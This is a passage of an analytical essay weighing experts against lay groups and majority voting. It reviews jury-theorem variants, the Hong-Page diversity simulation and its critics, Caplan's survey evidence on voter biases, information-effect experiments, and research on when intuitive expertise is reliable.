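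When the condition holds, a majority vote of more people is at least as accurate as a vote of fewer, but its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions on which voters are better than chance, plus half the share on which they are exactly at chance. If economists are better than chance on 80% of questions and worse on the rest, their majority vote can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many of them vote.

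This makes education and deliberation more valuable than they are in Condorcet's model, where a huge crowd hardly needs them. They raise the ceiling if they move voters from just below a 50% chance of being right to just above it on more questions. Because of the ceiling, an expert can also beat a crowd of any size. For example, an expert who is right 80% of the time will do better than a majority vote of a public that is better than chance on only 70% of questions.

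But even the revised theorem assumes that all voters are equally competent, so it does not directly compare experts with the public. If two people who are right 51% of the time join the panel of three experts who are right 80% of the time, and everybody gets one vote, the panel's accuracy falls from 89.6% to about 82.9%, even if the votes are independent. Two newcomers would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time to improve this panel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such differences in competence the main threat to the claim that larger groups are more reliable. It notes that drawing groups of every size at random from the same population can avoid the problem, but then a larger group is no longer the experts plus everybody else.

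### Why a committee of moderate size can do best

If adding equally good people can make a group worse, a committee might do better to stay small. *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* (Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, 2015) modelled committees that face easy questions, which most members get right, and hard ones, which most get wrong. It found that moderately sized groups tend to be the most accurate when easy questions are more common than hard ones and members' accuracy is further above 50% on easy questions than it is below 50% on hard ones.

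*Social learning strategies* (Galesic, 2017) estimates that individual experts in economics are right 86% of the time on easy questions and 43% on hard ones. If 60% of the questions are easy, one economist is right about 69% of the time, a majority of five about 73%, and a majority of 101 about 63%. A very large group gets all the easy questions right and all the hard ones wrong, for an accuracy of 60%. Five economists are right about 98% of the time on easy questions, so adding more helps little. On a hard question, most economists are wrong, but five drawn at random will quite often include at least three who are right. A larger group is less likely to have a majority who are right.

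This result differs from Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem because the two models assume different mixtures of questions. If voters are instead 43% accurate on the same 40% of hard questions, 57% accurate on another 40%, and 86% accurate on the remaining 20%, the ceiling is still 60%. But the majority's accuracy now rises towards that ceiling from about 57% as the group grows, so no small committee beats a large one. The gains on the questions at 57% exactly cancel the losses on those at 43%, which leaves the gains on the questions at 86%.

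The case for moderately sized committees depends on how many questions are only slightly easy. Galesic gives similar pairs of figures for elections (88% and 34%), medicine (81% and 41%) and general knowledge (86% and 38%). These averages don't show how many there are, because an average of 86% may include many questions that experts get right only 55% or 60% of the time. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, the effect does not depend on whether members follow an opinion leader or talk before voting. That makes it more robust, but doesn't show how difficulty varies across the questions a real committee faces.

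In *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, Kao and Couzin (2014) reached a similar result by modelling animals that choose between two options, such as two patches of food. Each animal follows either a cue that it observes independently or one that the whole group perceives in the same way. A large group is sure to benefit from its size only if more than half its members follow the independent cue *and* get correct information from it. Otherwise the shared cue decides the result, even if only a minority follow it.

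For example, suppose that independent observations are right 60% of the time and three-quarters of the group rely on them, so only 45% of the group have correct independent information. If the shared cue is no better than a coin toss, a single animal is right 57.5% of the time, a group of 17 about 65%, and a very large group only 50%. The mathematics is the same as in Galesic's model, where the question is easy when the shared cue is right and hard when it is wrong. If the shared cue is right 90% of the time, a very large group is also right 90% of the time, and the best smaller group, with about 40 members, is right only about 92% of the time.

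When the animals' behaviour did not depend on the cues' reliability, Kao and Couzin found that accuracy kept rising with group size in only 31% of the combinations of model settings they considered. The share was 50% when the animals always followed the more reliable cue. Nobody knows how often each setting occurs in nature or in politics, so these percentages don't show how often larger groups do better in practice. In their second model, where a disturbance such as turbulent water sometimes makes everyone's information worse, the best group size was usually either one or unlimited. Kao and Couzin assume that animals cannot detect when their information is correlated, but people can notice that they have all read the same newspaper and give its claims less weight.

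In other models, there are different reasons to limit a committee's size. *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2009) considers members who share the same aims but have to pay for information. The best size is again finite, but making the committee too large does little harm. If the best size were nine, any larger committee would still use its members' information more efficiently than a committee of seven.

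Galesic's result and Kao and Couzin's both compare small and large groups from the same population, so neither shows that a few experts beat the public. A government that accepted Galesic's model could pick five people at random from a large body of experts instead of looking for the best five. Galesic told the Santa Fe Institute that her results are no reason to abandon referendums or national elections, where people often want different things and there may be no right answer.

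Both results also concern majority votes, but groups can use information in other ways. *The more the merrier* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) explains that when people can recognise a correct solution once they see it, a group may need only one member who can find it. A larger group is then more likely to include such a person, even if most of its members would have voted for the wrong answer on their own.

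## Does a varied group solve problems better than a group of the best?

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a computer simulation of groups that search for a solution together instead of voting. Groups of problem-solvers picked at random did better than groups of those with the best individual scores, which Hong and Page summed up as "diversity trumps ability". *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that people have cited this result in a brief to the US Supreme Court and in support of a diversity requirement at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some philosophers have taken it as evidence that democracy solves problems better than rule by experts.

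### Nine solvers on a ring

The solvers in the simulation are simple programs that look for a high point on a ring of 2,000 points. Each point has a random height from 1 to 100, and a higher point stands for a better solution. Each solver has three different step sizes from 1 to 12 in a fixed order, which allows 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 different solvers. A solver checks the point that is its first step size ahead and moves there if that point is higher than its own. It then does the same with its second and third step sizes, and keeps cycling through all three until none leads to a higher point.

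*Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) follows one solver with step sizes 3, 8 and 2 that starts at point 1,987. Point 1,990 is lower, so the solver stays put. Point 1,995 is higher, so it moves there. It then checks points 1,997 and 1,998, and point 3, because the ring starts again after point 2,000. All are lower, so it stops at point 1,995, which has a height of 82.

A solver's score is the average height it reaches from all 2,000 starting points. Groups work as a relay, in which the first solver climbs until it gets stuck, the second continues from there, and so on round the group until no solver can find a higher point. When Grim and colleagues ran the contest on 1,000 random rings, the nine solvers with the best scores together reached an average height of 92.53, while nine random solvers reached 94.82. The difference is about 2%, but the random group won 97.6%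 of the time.

The best solvers lose because they are too alike. On one of the rings, all nine used the step sizes 4 and 12, and they had only five different step sizes between them. Nine random solvers have about eleven of the twelve possible step sizes on average. A group gets stuck only where none of its step sizes leads higher, so having more of them helps. At a randomly chosen point of height 90, a group with five step sizes has a 59% chance of getting stuck, compared with 31% for a group with eleven.

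### A theorem about copies

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the result. They assumed that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that every solver sometimes fails to find the best solution, that wherever one solver gets stuck another can make progress, and that one solver has the highest average score. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example with four possible solutions and three solvers:

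| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

Solver 1 is the best, with an average of 0.75 over the four starting points, while the other two average about 0.69. But if solver 1 starts at A, it gets stuck at B, and so would a hundred copies of it. Solver 2 can't leave A on its own, but it can move the group from B to C, and solver 1 can then move it from C to D. Together they reach D from every starting point.

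The theorem is about copies like these. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) explains it with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws of the die pick a random group, which almost certainly includes all six solvers and therefore finds the best solution. The other group is the best fifty solvers from 10,000 throws. The best solver will have come up well over a thousand times, so this group consists of fifty copies of it. They do no better than one copy, so the random group does better.

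So Thompson's example effectively compares all six solvers with the best one alone. But the varied group doesn't always need the best solver. Romaniega mistakenly writes that a group without solver 1 could not beat solver 1 in his example. Solvers 2 and 3 together reach C from A, B or C, so they average about 0.81.

### Which criticisms hold up

Thompson showed that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it. If two solutions are equally good, solvers may keep swapping one for the other without improving on either. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value. Page replied in 2015 that her counterexample was mistaken, because a condition in his 2007 book already ruled it out. Romaniega checked the book and found a different wording, which he thinks does not rule out the counterexample. Grim and colleagues think the book had dealt with the problem. Either way, the 2004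 version needed a correction, which is easy to make.

Thompson's more serious charge is that the corrected theorem is trivial, because its assumptions almost immediately imply that the whole group always succeeds and that the best solver sometimes fails. Landemore and Sakai (2024), in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, concede that it is trivial in a sense, but reply that the conclusion of every theorem, including Condorcet's, is already contained in its premises. This doesn't really answer Thompson. It takes some work to get from Condorcet's premises about individual voters to the reliability of a large majority, while Romaniega proves the main point of Hong and Page's theorem in a few lines.

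She and Romaniega are also right that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring. Hong and Page consider whether a firm with 1,000 applicants should hire twenty high scorers or twenty people at random, but their theorem covers neither group. It assumes an unlimited supply of copies of each problem solver, and that the copies can't divide up the work. Thompson points out that ten copies of one program would each paint the same wall of a house, while ten people would probably split up the walls.

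Page has become more cautious about what he and Hong proved. In his 2007 book, he wrote that the claim was "true, just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". In his 2015 reply, which Landemore and Sakai quote, he said that nobody could prove that diverse groups always outperform groups of the best, and that he and Hong had only identified conditions under which they do.

None of this refutes the simulation, where the best group consists of nine different solvers. Thompson reproduced its result with groups of ten and step sizes up to 20. She also noticed that the simulation breaks the theorem's assumptions, because every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest lies within 20 steps ahead of it, which happens about 1% of the time. The theorem therefore can't explain the simulation's result, but the theorem's triviality doesn't count against the simulation either.

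Thompson attributed the random group's success to randomness rather than diversity. When she built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than a typical random group. But that measure depends only on whether two solvers have different numbers in the same position. The solvers (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) get the maximum score, although they all use the same three step sizes. Grim and colleagues answered her objection by building groups that covered as many step sizes as possible, which clearly beat the random groups.

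Daniel Kuehn defended Hong and Page in 2017. According to Grim and colleagues, he argued that Thompson's remaining criticisms do little to undermine political theorists' use of the result. Whether he is right depends on what the theorists claim. The simulation is enough to show that a varied group *can* beat a group of the best, but not that varied groups usually do.

Romaniega, who last revised his paper in January 2025, makes this point with a rival theorem in which ability trumps diversity. He gives the more varied group one member who, in one situation, makes the solution worse. He also assumes that a group stops in disagreement whenever one member reverses another's move. The varied group then sometimes stops too early, while a less varied group whose members never make a solution worse always finds the best one. Romaniega admits that we can learn nothing about society from his theorem.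 Its assumptions build in its conclusion, much as Hong and Page's do, but it shows that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

### When skill carries over to new problems

The "best" solvers in the original simulation are not experts in Goldman's sense, because they can't be relied on to answer new questions. Every point on the ring has its own random height, so a step size that works well on one ring does so by luck and is no more likely than any other to work on the next. Over 100 random rings, Grim and colleagues found each of the twelve step sizes in 20% to 30% of the top solvers, close to the 25% expected by chance.

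To make room for skill, the researchers smoothed the ring. They gave random heights to only some of the points and joined these with straight slopes, so that nearby solutions had similar values. The smoothing factor is roughly the average distance between those points. Holman and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, measured how well a solver's score on one half of a ring predicted its score on the other half:

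| Smoothing factor | Variation in scores on one half explained by the other | Better group in the relay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | random |
| 1 | 61% | random |
| 2 | 86% | random |
| 3 | 90% | random |
| 4 | 92% | roughly equal |
| 10 | 88% | best |

On the smoother rings, the same kinds of solver kept scoring highest. At a smoothing factor of 10, all the top solvers had step size 12, which jumps across valleys, and 97% had step size 1, which climbs a slope without overshooting the top. The top solvers were still very alike, but now they shared the most useful methods. The best group had only a small advantage over the random group, however. At a smoothing factor of 6, it averaged 76.0 out of 100, compared with 75.6 for the random group.

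A random group can sometimes beat real experts if the experts all know the same things. Grim and colleagues suggest that diversity wins only where it is doubtful that the best performers are experts, but the table doesn't quite support this. The random group still wins at smoothing factors of 2 and 3, where skill carries over almost as well as it ever does.

Three other changes to the simulation also matter:

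- **More methods:** with a smoothing factor of 8, the random group wins again once step sizes can go up to 24. As a rough rule, it wins when the largest step size is at least three times the smoothing factor.
- **Working in parallel:** in a "tournament", all the solvers search from the same point, the group moves to the best point that anyone has found, and they all search again. This helps the random group, especially when there are more than about ten step sizes. Hong and Page had reported that it made no difference.
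- **Larger groups:** groups of three usually do better with the best solvers, while groups of nine give variety more of a chance.

Holman and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of solver. On smoother rings, the best relay teams had one or two random members among the experts, while in tournaments a roughly equal mix did best. A few outsiders may therefore help an expert panel more than another expert with the same training would.

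It is hard to know when this advice applies to real groups. In *Comments on “Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes”*, Mayo-Wilson compares the problem to choosing a team to explore the American West before anybody has mapped it. The right team depends on how rugged the land is, which is what the explorers are trying to find out. We also don't know how many different methods people use.

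Mayo-Wilson also guesses that in 2003 a random team of professional basketball players would have beaten five clones of Kobe Bryant, the best player in the league, because some of the random team would have passed the ball and played defence. He is probably right, but everyone on the random team would be an expert, so the example supports choosing experts with different skills rather than choosing members of the public.

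### From varied solvers to democracy

Landemore uses Hong and Page's result to argue for democracy. She holds that a group's variety of ways of thinking often matters more than its members' ability, and that the easiest way to get more variety is to include more people, a claim she calls "numbers trump ability". Nobody can predict which political problems will arise, so nobody can choose in advance the people whose ideas will be needed. She therefore thinks it is best to include everyone, or a random sample if that is impractical, and to reject bad ideas through deliberation.

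The simulation supports Landemore's claim about variety only for some kinds of problem. She has said that a random group of people who think differently is better than "a bunch of Einsteins". But the theorem treats a group of the best solvers as equivalent to a single one, and the top solvers on a random ring are lucky rather than expert. Holman and colleagues found that the most varied group did best under the original settings and the group of top performers did worst. On most of the smoother rings, the most varied group did worse than any group with even one expert.

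Landemore now accepts part of this. She and Sakai searched 2,662 publications that cited Hong and Page's work and looked closely at eleven. They found that varied groups do better when problems are very unpredictable, while experts do better when problems are more predictable. They conclude that politics needs experts in some contexts. They present the advantage of variety on unpredictable problems as robust, although in one of the studies it disappeared under a different model. The eight simulation studies come from only four research teams, and most of them reuse Hong and Page's ring, so if the ring is misleading, most of these studies will be misleading in the same way.

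To decide which political questions are unpredictable, Landemore and Sakai use an index that counts how often newspapers mention uncertainty alongside each area of policy. Health care scores highest, so they assign it to citizens, and monetary policy scores lowest, so they assign it to experts. They acknowledge that it is crude to treat this index as a measure of unpredictability. On a random ring, a solver who knows how good one solution is learns nothing about the solutions next to it. But newspapers may often mention uncertainty in health care even though a doctor's or an economist's knowledge of one reform still helps them judge the next.

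Landemore never formalised or tested her claim that "numbers trump ability", as she and Sakai acknowledge, though they cite simulations that partly support it. In the original simulation, nine random solvers have about 93% of the step sizes between them and twenty have over 99%, so a million would add almost nothing. More people help if there are many more methods. If there were 1,000 methods and each person knew three at random, twenty people would know about 6% of them and a thousand people about 95%. But Mayo-Wilson suspects that similar schooling and training leave large parts of the population with similar methods, in which case adding people would bring in fewer new methods.

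Landemore's argument from uncertainty is stronger. If we can't predict which problems we'll face, permanently excluding a group could lose us knowledge we later need. Romaniega replies that the same uncertainty is a reason to choose competent people who can cope with whatever comes up. I doubt either argument settles the matter, because a society could give everyone a voice and still rely more on those with a good record.

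Landemore's claim that deliberation weeds out bad ideas depends most heavily on the model. She argues that another uninformed participant can delay a good decision but not spoil it. This is true by design in the simulation, because every solver sees the true height of every point it looks at and never moves to a lower one, so an extra member can't make the group's result worse. Romaniega adds that under the theorem's assumptions, deliberation always ends in unanimity, while Landemore says that real deliberation rarely does.

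Landemore and Sakai answer that a model can explain a mechanism without being realistic. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, also argues that critics are wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. Simplification is reasonable for showing how varied methods can help a group, but much less so for ranking democracy above rule by experts, because the simplified model leaves out the main risk of including people who know little.

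According to democracy.community, Landemore still argues in her 2026 book that ordinary people who think differently will solve problems better than experts who all went to the same elite universities. Even if that is true, a government could choose experts from different backgrounds. To prefer ordinary citizens to a varied group of experts, it would also need to know that citizens can recognise a better policy when somebody proposes it. If many of them mistake the same worse policy for a better one, adding more people could move the group away from the best answer.

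## Do the public's errors cancel out or lean one way?

A single vote almost never decides a national election, so people have little selfish reason to study tariffs or pension law before voting, and most know very little about politics. Many economists and political scientists have still expected elections to turn out well. They hope that people who know nothing vote more or less at random, so that their votes cancel out and the few who know something decide the result.

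Suppose 1,000 people vote on two policies, one of which is better. A hundred of them know which one it is, and the other 900 guess. If the guessers split evenly, their votes cancel out and the better policy wins 550 to 450.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2007), in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, describes a more extreme version, in which 99% of voters guess and the informed 1% still decide the outcome. This works only in a large electorate. Among 1,000 voters, the random guesses would often outweigh the ten informed votes, and the better policy would win only about 62% of the time. Among a million, it would win virtually every time, as in Condorcet's theorem.

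Now suppose the guessers lean toward the worse policy by 56% to 44%. Of the 900, 504 vote for it and 396 vote for the better one. The 100 informed voters raise the better policy's total to 496, so it loses by eight votes.

In general, if a share k of voters know which policy is better and vote for it, and a share q of the rest guess correctly, the better policy gets k + (1 − k)q of the vote. It loses if q is below (½ − k)/(1 − k). With 10% informed, this limit is 44.4%, so the guessers can lean the wrong way by 55 to 45 without changing the result. With 1% informed, the limit is 49.5%, and a lean of 51 to 49 is enough to elect the worse policy. Informed voters may also disagree. If 60 of the hundred informed voters favour the better policy and 40 the worse one, the better policy leads by only 20 votes among them, and a wrong-way lean of 52 to 48 among the guessers would outweigh that lead.

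### Economists and everybody else

Caplan thinks that voters' errors about economics lean heavily. His main evidence is a telephone survey that the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University ran in 1996. They put the same questions to 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists with doctorates, all of whom worked full-time as economists and specialised in domestic policy. Caplan sorts the disagreements into four biases:

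- **Anti-market bias:** people underestimate the benefits of markets.
- **Anti-foreign bias:** they underestimate the benefits of dealing with foreigners.
- **Make-work bias:** they underestimate the benefits of saving labour, and treat jobs rather than production as the measure of prosperity.
- **Pessimistic bias:** they think the economy is in worse shape than it is, and getting worse.

For some questions, interviewers read out possible reasons why the economy was not doing better. People called each one a major reason (2), a minor reason (1) or not a reason at all (0). Caplan (2001), in *What Makes People Think like Economists?*, gives the average answers, including these:

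| Possible reason | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.17 |
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.29 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.57 | 1.63 |
| People are not saving enough | 1.39 | 1.50 |

People who picked answers at random would average about 1. On the first four reasons, the public's average was further from the economists' average than random answers would be, so random guessing can't explain the gap. On the last two, the groups nearly agreed.

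Most of the gap between economists and the public remained when Caplan tested whether the economists were the biased ones. They were much richer than the public and felt more secure in their jobs, and 95% of them were men. Caplan estimated how people's answers varied with income, job security, sex, party, ideology and other characteristics, then predicted the answers of someone who was average in all these respects but had a doctorate in economics. If economists' privileges and politics explained their views, this person would agree with the public. Self-interest explained less than 20% of the gap, and controlling for ideology slightly widened it, because the economists were a little to the left of the public. The effect of economic training also remained large when Caplan (2002, *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*) controlled for general education.

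This is good evidence that the two groups disagree for reasons other than money and party, but weaker evidence that the public is wrong, because there is no established correct answer to whether high profits are a "major reason" for something. Caplan argues that we should normally trust experts, and that the main accusations of bias against economists have failed. But his method could not detect a mistake that economists learn as part of their training.

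The blog post *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?* objects that these are better described as correlated errors if people make them mainly because they don't know economics. A shared mistake moves an election result whether it comes from prejudice or ignorance, but ignorance should be easier to cure. Caplan's own data give some support to this more hopeful view. On 19 of the 37 questions, general education moved people's answers in the same direction as economic training, and it moved them the opposite way on only two.

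The gap has also appeared in newer surveys. According to Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else*, Sapienza and Zingales compared the answers of 41 senior academic economists and a representative sample of American households to 19 questions. The answers differed by 35 percentage points on average. About three-quarters of the public thought a "Buy American" policy was good for manufacturing employment, compared with 11% of the economists.

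### What would people want if they knew more?

Some political scientists compare the public with a better-informed version of itself rather than with experts. Althaus (1998) did this in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, using American election surveys from 1988 and 1992. In this kind of study, the researcher fits a statistical model that predicts each person's opinion from their political knowledge and characteristics such as income, sex and education. The effect of knowledge can vary between groups. The researcher then sets everybody's knowledge to the top of the scale in the model, leaves their other characteristics unchanged, and averages the predicted opinions.

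A lack of knowledge can change the result of a vote even if uninformed people split evenly. In a hypothetical town voting on a bus subsidy, 60% of voters are tenants and 40% are homeowners. A fifth of the tenants and three-fifths of the owners understand what the subsidy would do. Of those who understand it, 70% of tenants and 30% of owners are in favour, while everyone else splits 50–50. The subsidy gets 47.6% of the vote and fails. If everyone understood it, it would get 54% and pass. Because the uninformed votes cancel out, the informed voters decide the result, and two-thirds of them are owners, although owners make up only 40% of all voters.

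Althaus found that political knowledge is low and unevenly spread across social groups, which often distorts what surveys show people want. On some issues the public looks more progressive than it would if everyone were well informed, and on others more conservative.

These estimates assume that an uninformed tenant would think like an informed tenant if she had the same knowledge. But people who know a lot about politics also tend to be more interested in it, follow different media and hear more from party leaders. If the model leaves out these differences, the estimated effect of knowledge will include their effects too. The same problem applies to Caplan's imaginary economist, since people who choose to study economics may already have liked markets.

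Researchers can avoid this problem by giving facts to people chosen at random. Martin Gilens did so in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), and found that specific facts, such as how little of the US federal budget goes to foreign aid, changed people's political views. He also found that tests of general political knowledge did not capture this effect well, since someone can name every member of the cabinet without knowing how much the government spends on foreign aid.

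Learning one fact made people in a 2020 German experiment less likely to support higher public spending on schools. *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the 3,133 adults surveyed, 77% of those who received no information wanted an increase, compared with 59% of those who first learned that Germany spent €7,300 per pupil each year. A third group could click to see the figure. Fewer than a quarter did, and 72% of the group wanted an increase.

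Many people had probably assumed that schools got much less. In a parallel survey, members of the public put the figure at €4,684 on average, while economics professors put it at €7,646. The public's errors about spending did not cancel out, and they seem to have affected what people wanted. But 59% isn't necessarily the fully informed answer. People who see a large sum with nothing to compare it with may think spending is generous, and they might change their minds again if they also learned what a teacher costs.

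### Predicting the German experiment

Grewenig and colleagues also asked 127 economics professors and about 6,200 members of the public to predict the results of this experiment. For each of the three groups, they had to guess what percentage wanted more spending. The main comparison uses the 1,024 members of the public who got no special help:

| Group in the experiment | Actual support | Public's average guess | Economists' average guess |
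|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 47% | 65% |
| Told the spending figure | 59% | 41% | 49% |
| Could click to see it | 72% | 40% | 53% |

The public's average guesses were too low by 30, 18 and 32 percentage points, and the economists' by 12, 10 and 19. The economists were clearly more accurate, but they erred in the same direction as the public. Averaging over a thousand people did not help the public much. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% each time would have been closer than the public's average for all three groups, and closer than the economists' average for one.

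The rest of the public sample got some form of help. The researchers told some of them that 78% of people in a similar survey the year before had wanted more spending. Their average guess for the uninformed group rose only to 53%, although 78% was almost exactly right. Offering a euro for a correct answer raised the average to 50%, and having people answer the spending question themselves first made almost no difference.

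The economists' advantage was less consistent in predicting the *effects* of information. Telling people the figure lowered support by 18 points, while the economists' guesses implied a fall of 16 and the public's a fall of only 6. Merely offering the figure lowered support by 5 points, and the public's implied fall of 7 was closer to this than the economists' 12. Grewenig and colleagues conclude that experts predict such effects far more accurately, but this is true only of the effect of telling people the figure.

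Their experiment tests how well people predict other people's opinions, and is weaker evidence of whether they can predict what a school policy would do. The professors who specialised in the economics of education did no better than the rest, though there were only nine of them. Grewenig and colleagues think reasoning more systematically helped the economists. Members of the public who said they had used knowledge or deduction guessed 57% for the uninformed group, while those who relied on gut feeling guessed 44%.

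### Cues and stable opinions

People can vote sensibly without knowing much about a policy if they know who supports it. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated proposals about car insurance, and the insurance industry spent more than $65 million on the campaign. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters about what the proposals would do and which ones the industry supported. Voters who knew little about the proposals but did know the industry's position differed from well-informed voters by less than three percentage points on all five. Those who knew little about the proposals and didn't know the industry's position either differed by 8 to 49 points.

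Lupia's test of knowledge was too easy, because people earned marks for leaving wrong options blank. Somebody guessing at random had nearly an even chance of counting as well informed. If wrong answers lose marks instead, the differences between well-informed and less-informed voters are 3 to 8 points among those with the cue and 11 to 36 among those without it. Cues still help a great deal, but they don't fully replace knowledge.

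Voting like well-informed people is only useful if well-informed people vote well. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, checked this by interviewing 1,002 voters as they left polling stations in San Diego in 2008. California was voting on whether to make utilities produce half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. As in Lupia's study, people who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted much like those who knew basic facts about it. But neither group was more likely than uninformed voters to vote in line with its own stated views on renewable energy. Most voters at every level of knowledge did so, and the most common mismatch was to support renewable energy but vote against the measure. Burnett and colleagues suggest that people may vote no when a proposal confuses them. If so, uninformed votes lean towards keeping things as they are. (Some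 of these voters may simply have thought it was a badly designed law.)

In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) defend the public on different grounds. They looked at 1,128 policy questions that pollsters asked Americans more than once between 1935 and the late 1980s. The overall result changed by less than six percentage points on 58% of them. Larger changes usually followed events or news, and opinion seldom swung back and forth. Because individuals often give different answers from one interview to the next, Page and Shapiro infer that the random changes in individual answers cancel out and leave a meaningful collective opinion.

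This stability is good evidence that public opinion isn't just noise, but a shared bias is stable too, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high. Page and Shapiro worry that officials and the media sometimes mislead everyone in the same direction, especially about foreign affairs. They also found that public opinion shifted substantially after experts and commentators gave their views on television news, so public opinion already includes some expert opinion, along with any mistakes the experts make.

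### Can knowledge make people more partisan?

Knowledgeable people may also use their skills to defend what they already believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) by giving 1,111 Americans a table of results to interpret. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. People did better without the cream, since 84% of non-users improved, compared with 75% of users. But the cream seems to work if you look only at the 223 users who got better.

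Other participants saw the same numbers relabelled as changes in crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed more than less numerate ones. Kahan and colleagues suggest that numerate people check the arithmetic more carefully when they dislike the obvious answer.

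Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. It is therefore doubtful that skill with numbers generally makes partisan bias worse, although numerate people may be just as partisan as everyone else.

Even if Kahan is right, partisan errors may do less damage in a large electorate than in a small panel. Left-wing and right-wing voters tend to err in opposite directions, so some of their errors cancel out. A panel loses this protection if most of its members are on the same side. Among the economists in the 1996 survey, 38% were Democrats and 20% Republicans, compared with 34% and 30% of the public. Party loyalty doesn't explain their disagreement with the public about markets, but on a question that divides the parties, a panel with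 this balance could lean one way when the electorate doesn't.

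## In which tasks do experts reliably outdo lay groups?

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the leading chess player of the time, played one game over the internet against the public. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted on Black's moves, and the move with the most votes was played. Microsoft, which hosted the game, feared that Kasparov would win easily, because another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of voters in 1996. So it recruited four players aged 14 to 19 to recommend moves, and set up a forum where voters could discuss them. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

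His opponents worked together rather than guessing separately. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, gathered the forum's ideas into one constantly updated analysis, and players stronger than her began sending her theirs. Voters followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th, sometimes against all three of the other advisers. Computers later proved that the position after move 50 was a theoretical draw. On move 54, the other three advisers recommended moves that would have kept the draw, but the voters chose Krush's, which lost.

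One game against the best player in the world can't show how the team would have done against an ordinary grandmaster, whom it might well have beaten. Kasparov missed a win on move 38, and he sometimes took advice from two other players. But chess does favour reliable experts, because a good move later doesn't cancel out a losing one. A player who avoids losing mistakes on 98% of moves has a 29% chance of getting through 62 moves without one, compared with 73% for a player who avoids them on 99.5% of moves.

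### Where experience teaches people something

Chess players can become this reliable because the game gives them good information and they soon find out when they were wrong. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), argue that intuitive skill needs both of these things. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein had studied professionals whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions:

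- **A regular environment:** there must be cues that reliably indicate what is happening or what will happen next.
- **A chance to learn:** people need long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who asked them about particular cases found warning signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few of these signs were the opposite of those in adults. A thousand parents who relied on what they knew about sick adults would probably misread them in the same way, so averaging their opinions would not help.

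A crowd can also share a mistake on a problem that takes hardly any training to solve. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at the most selective American universities got this wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones. A vote at one of those less selective universities would almost certainly choose the wrong answer, while a single student who checked the sum would get it right.

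People learn much less from experience when either condition fails. A share's price already reflects most of what the public knows, so a trader has little left to learn from. Feedback can also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor whose predictions about which patients would develop typhoid came true because he was infecting them. He made his predictions by feeling patients' tongues, and he didn't wash his hands in between.

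People can't tell by introspection whether their intuition is accurate. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that competence depends partly on the task. Kahneman and Klein summarise his review of the evidence on different professions:

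| Experts did well | Experts did poorly | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Stockbrokers | Nurses |
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists | Physicians |
| Chess masters, test pilots | Court judges, intelligence analysts | Auditors |
| Accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters | College admissions officers, personnel selectors | |

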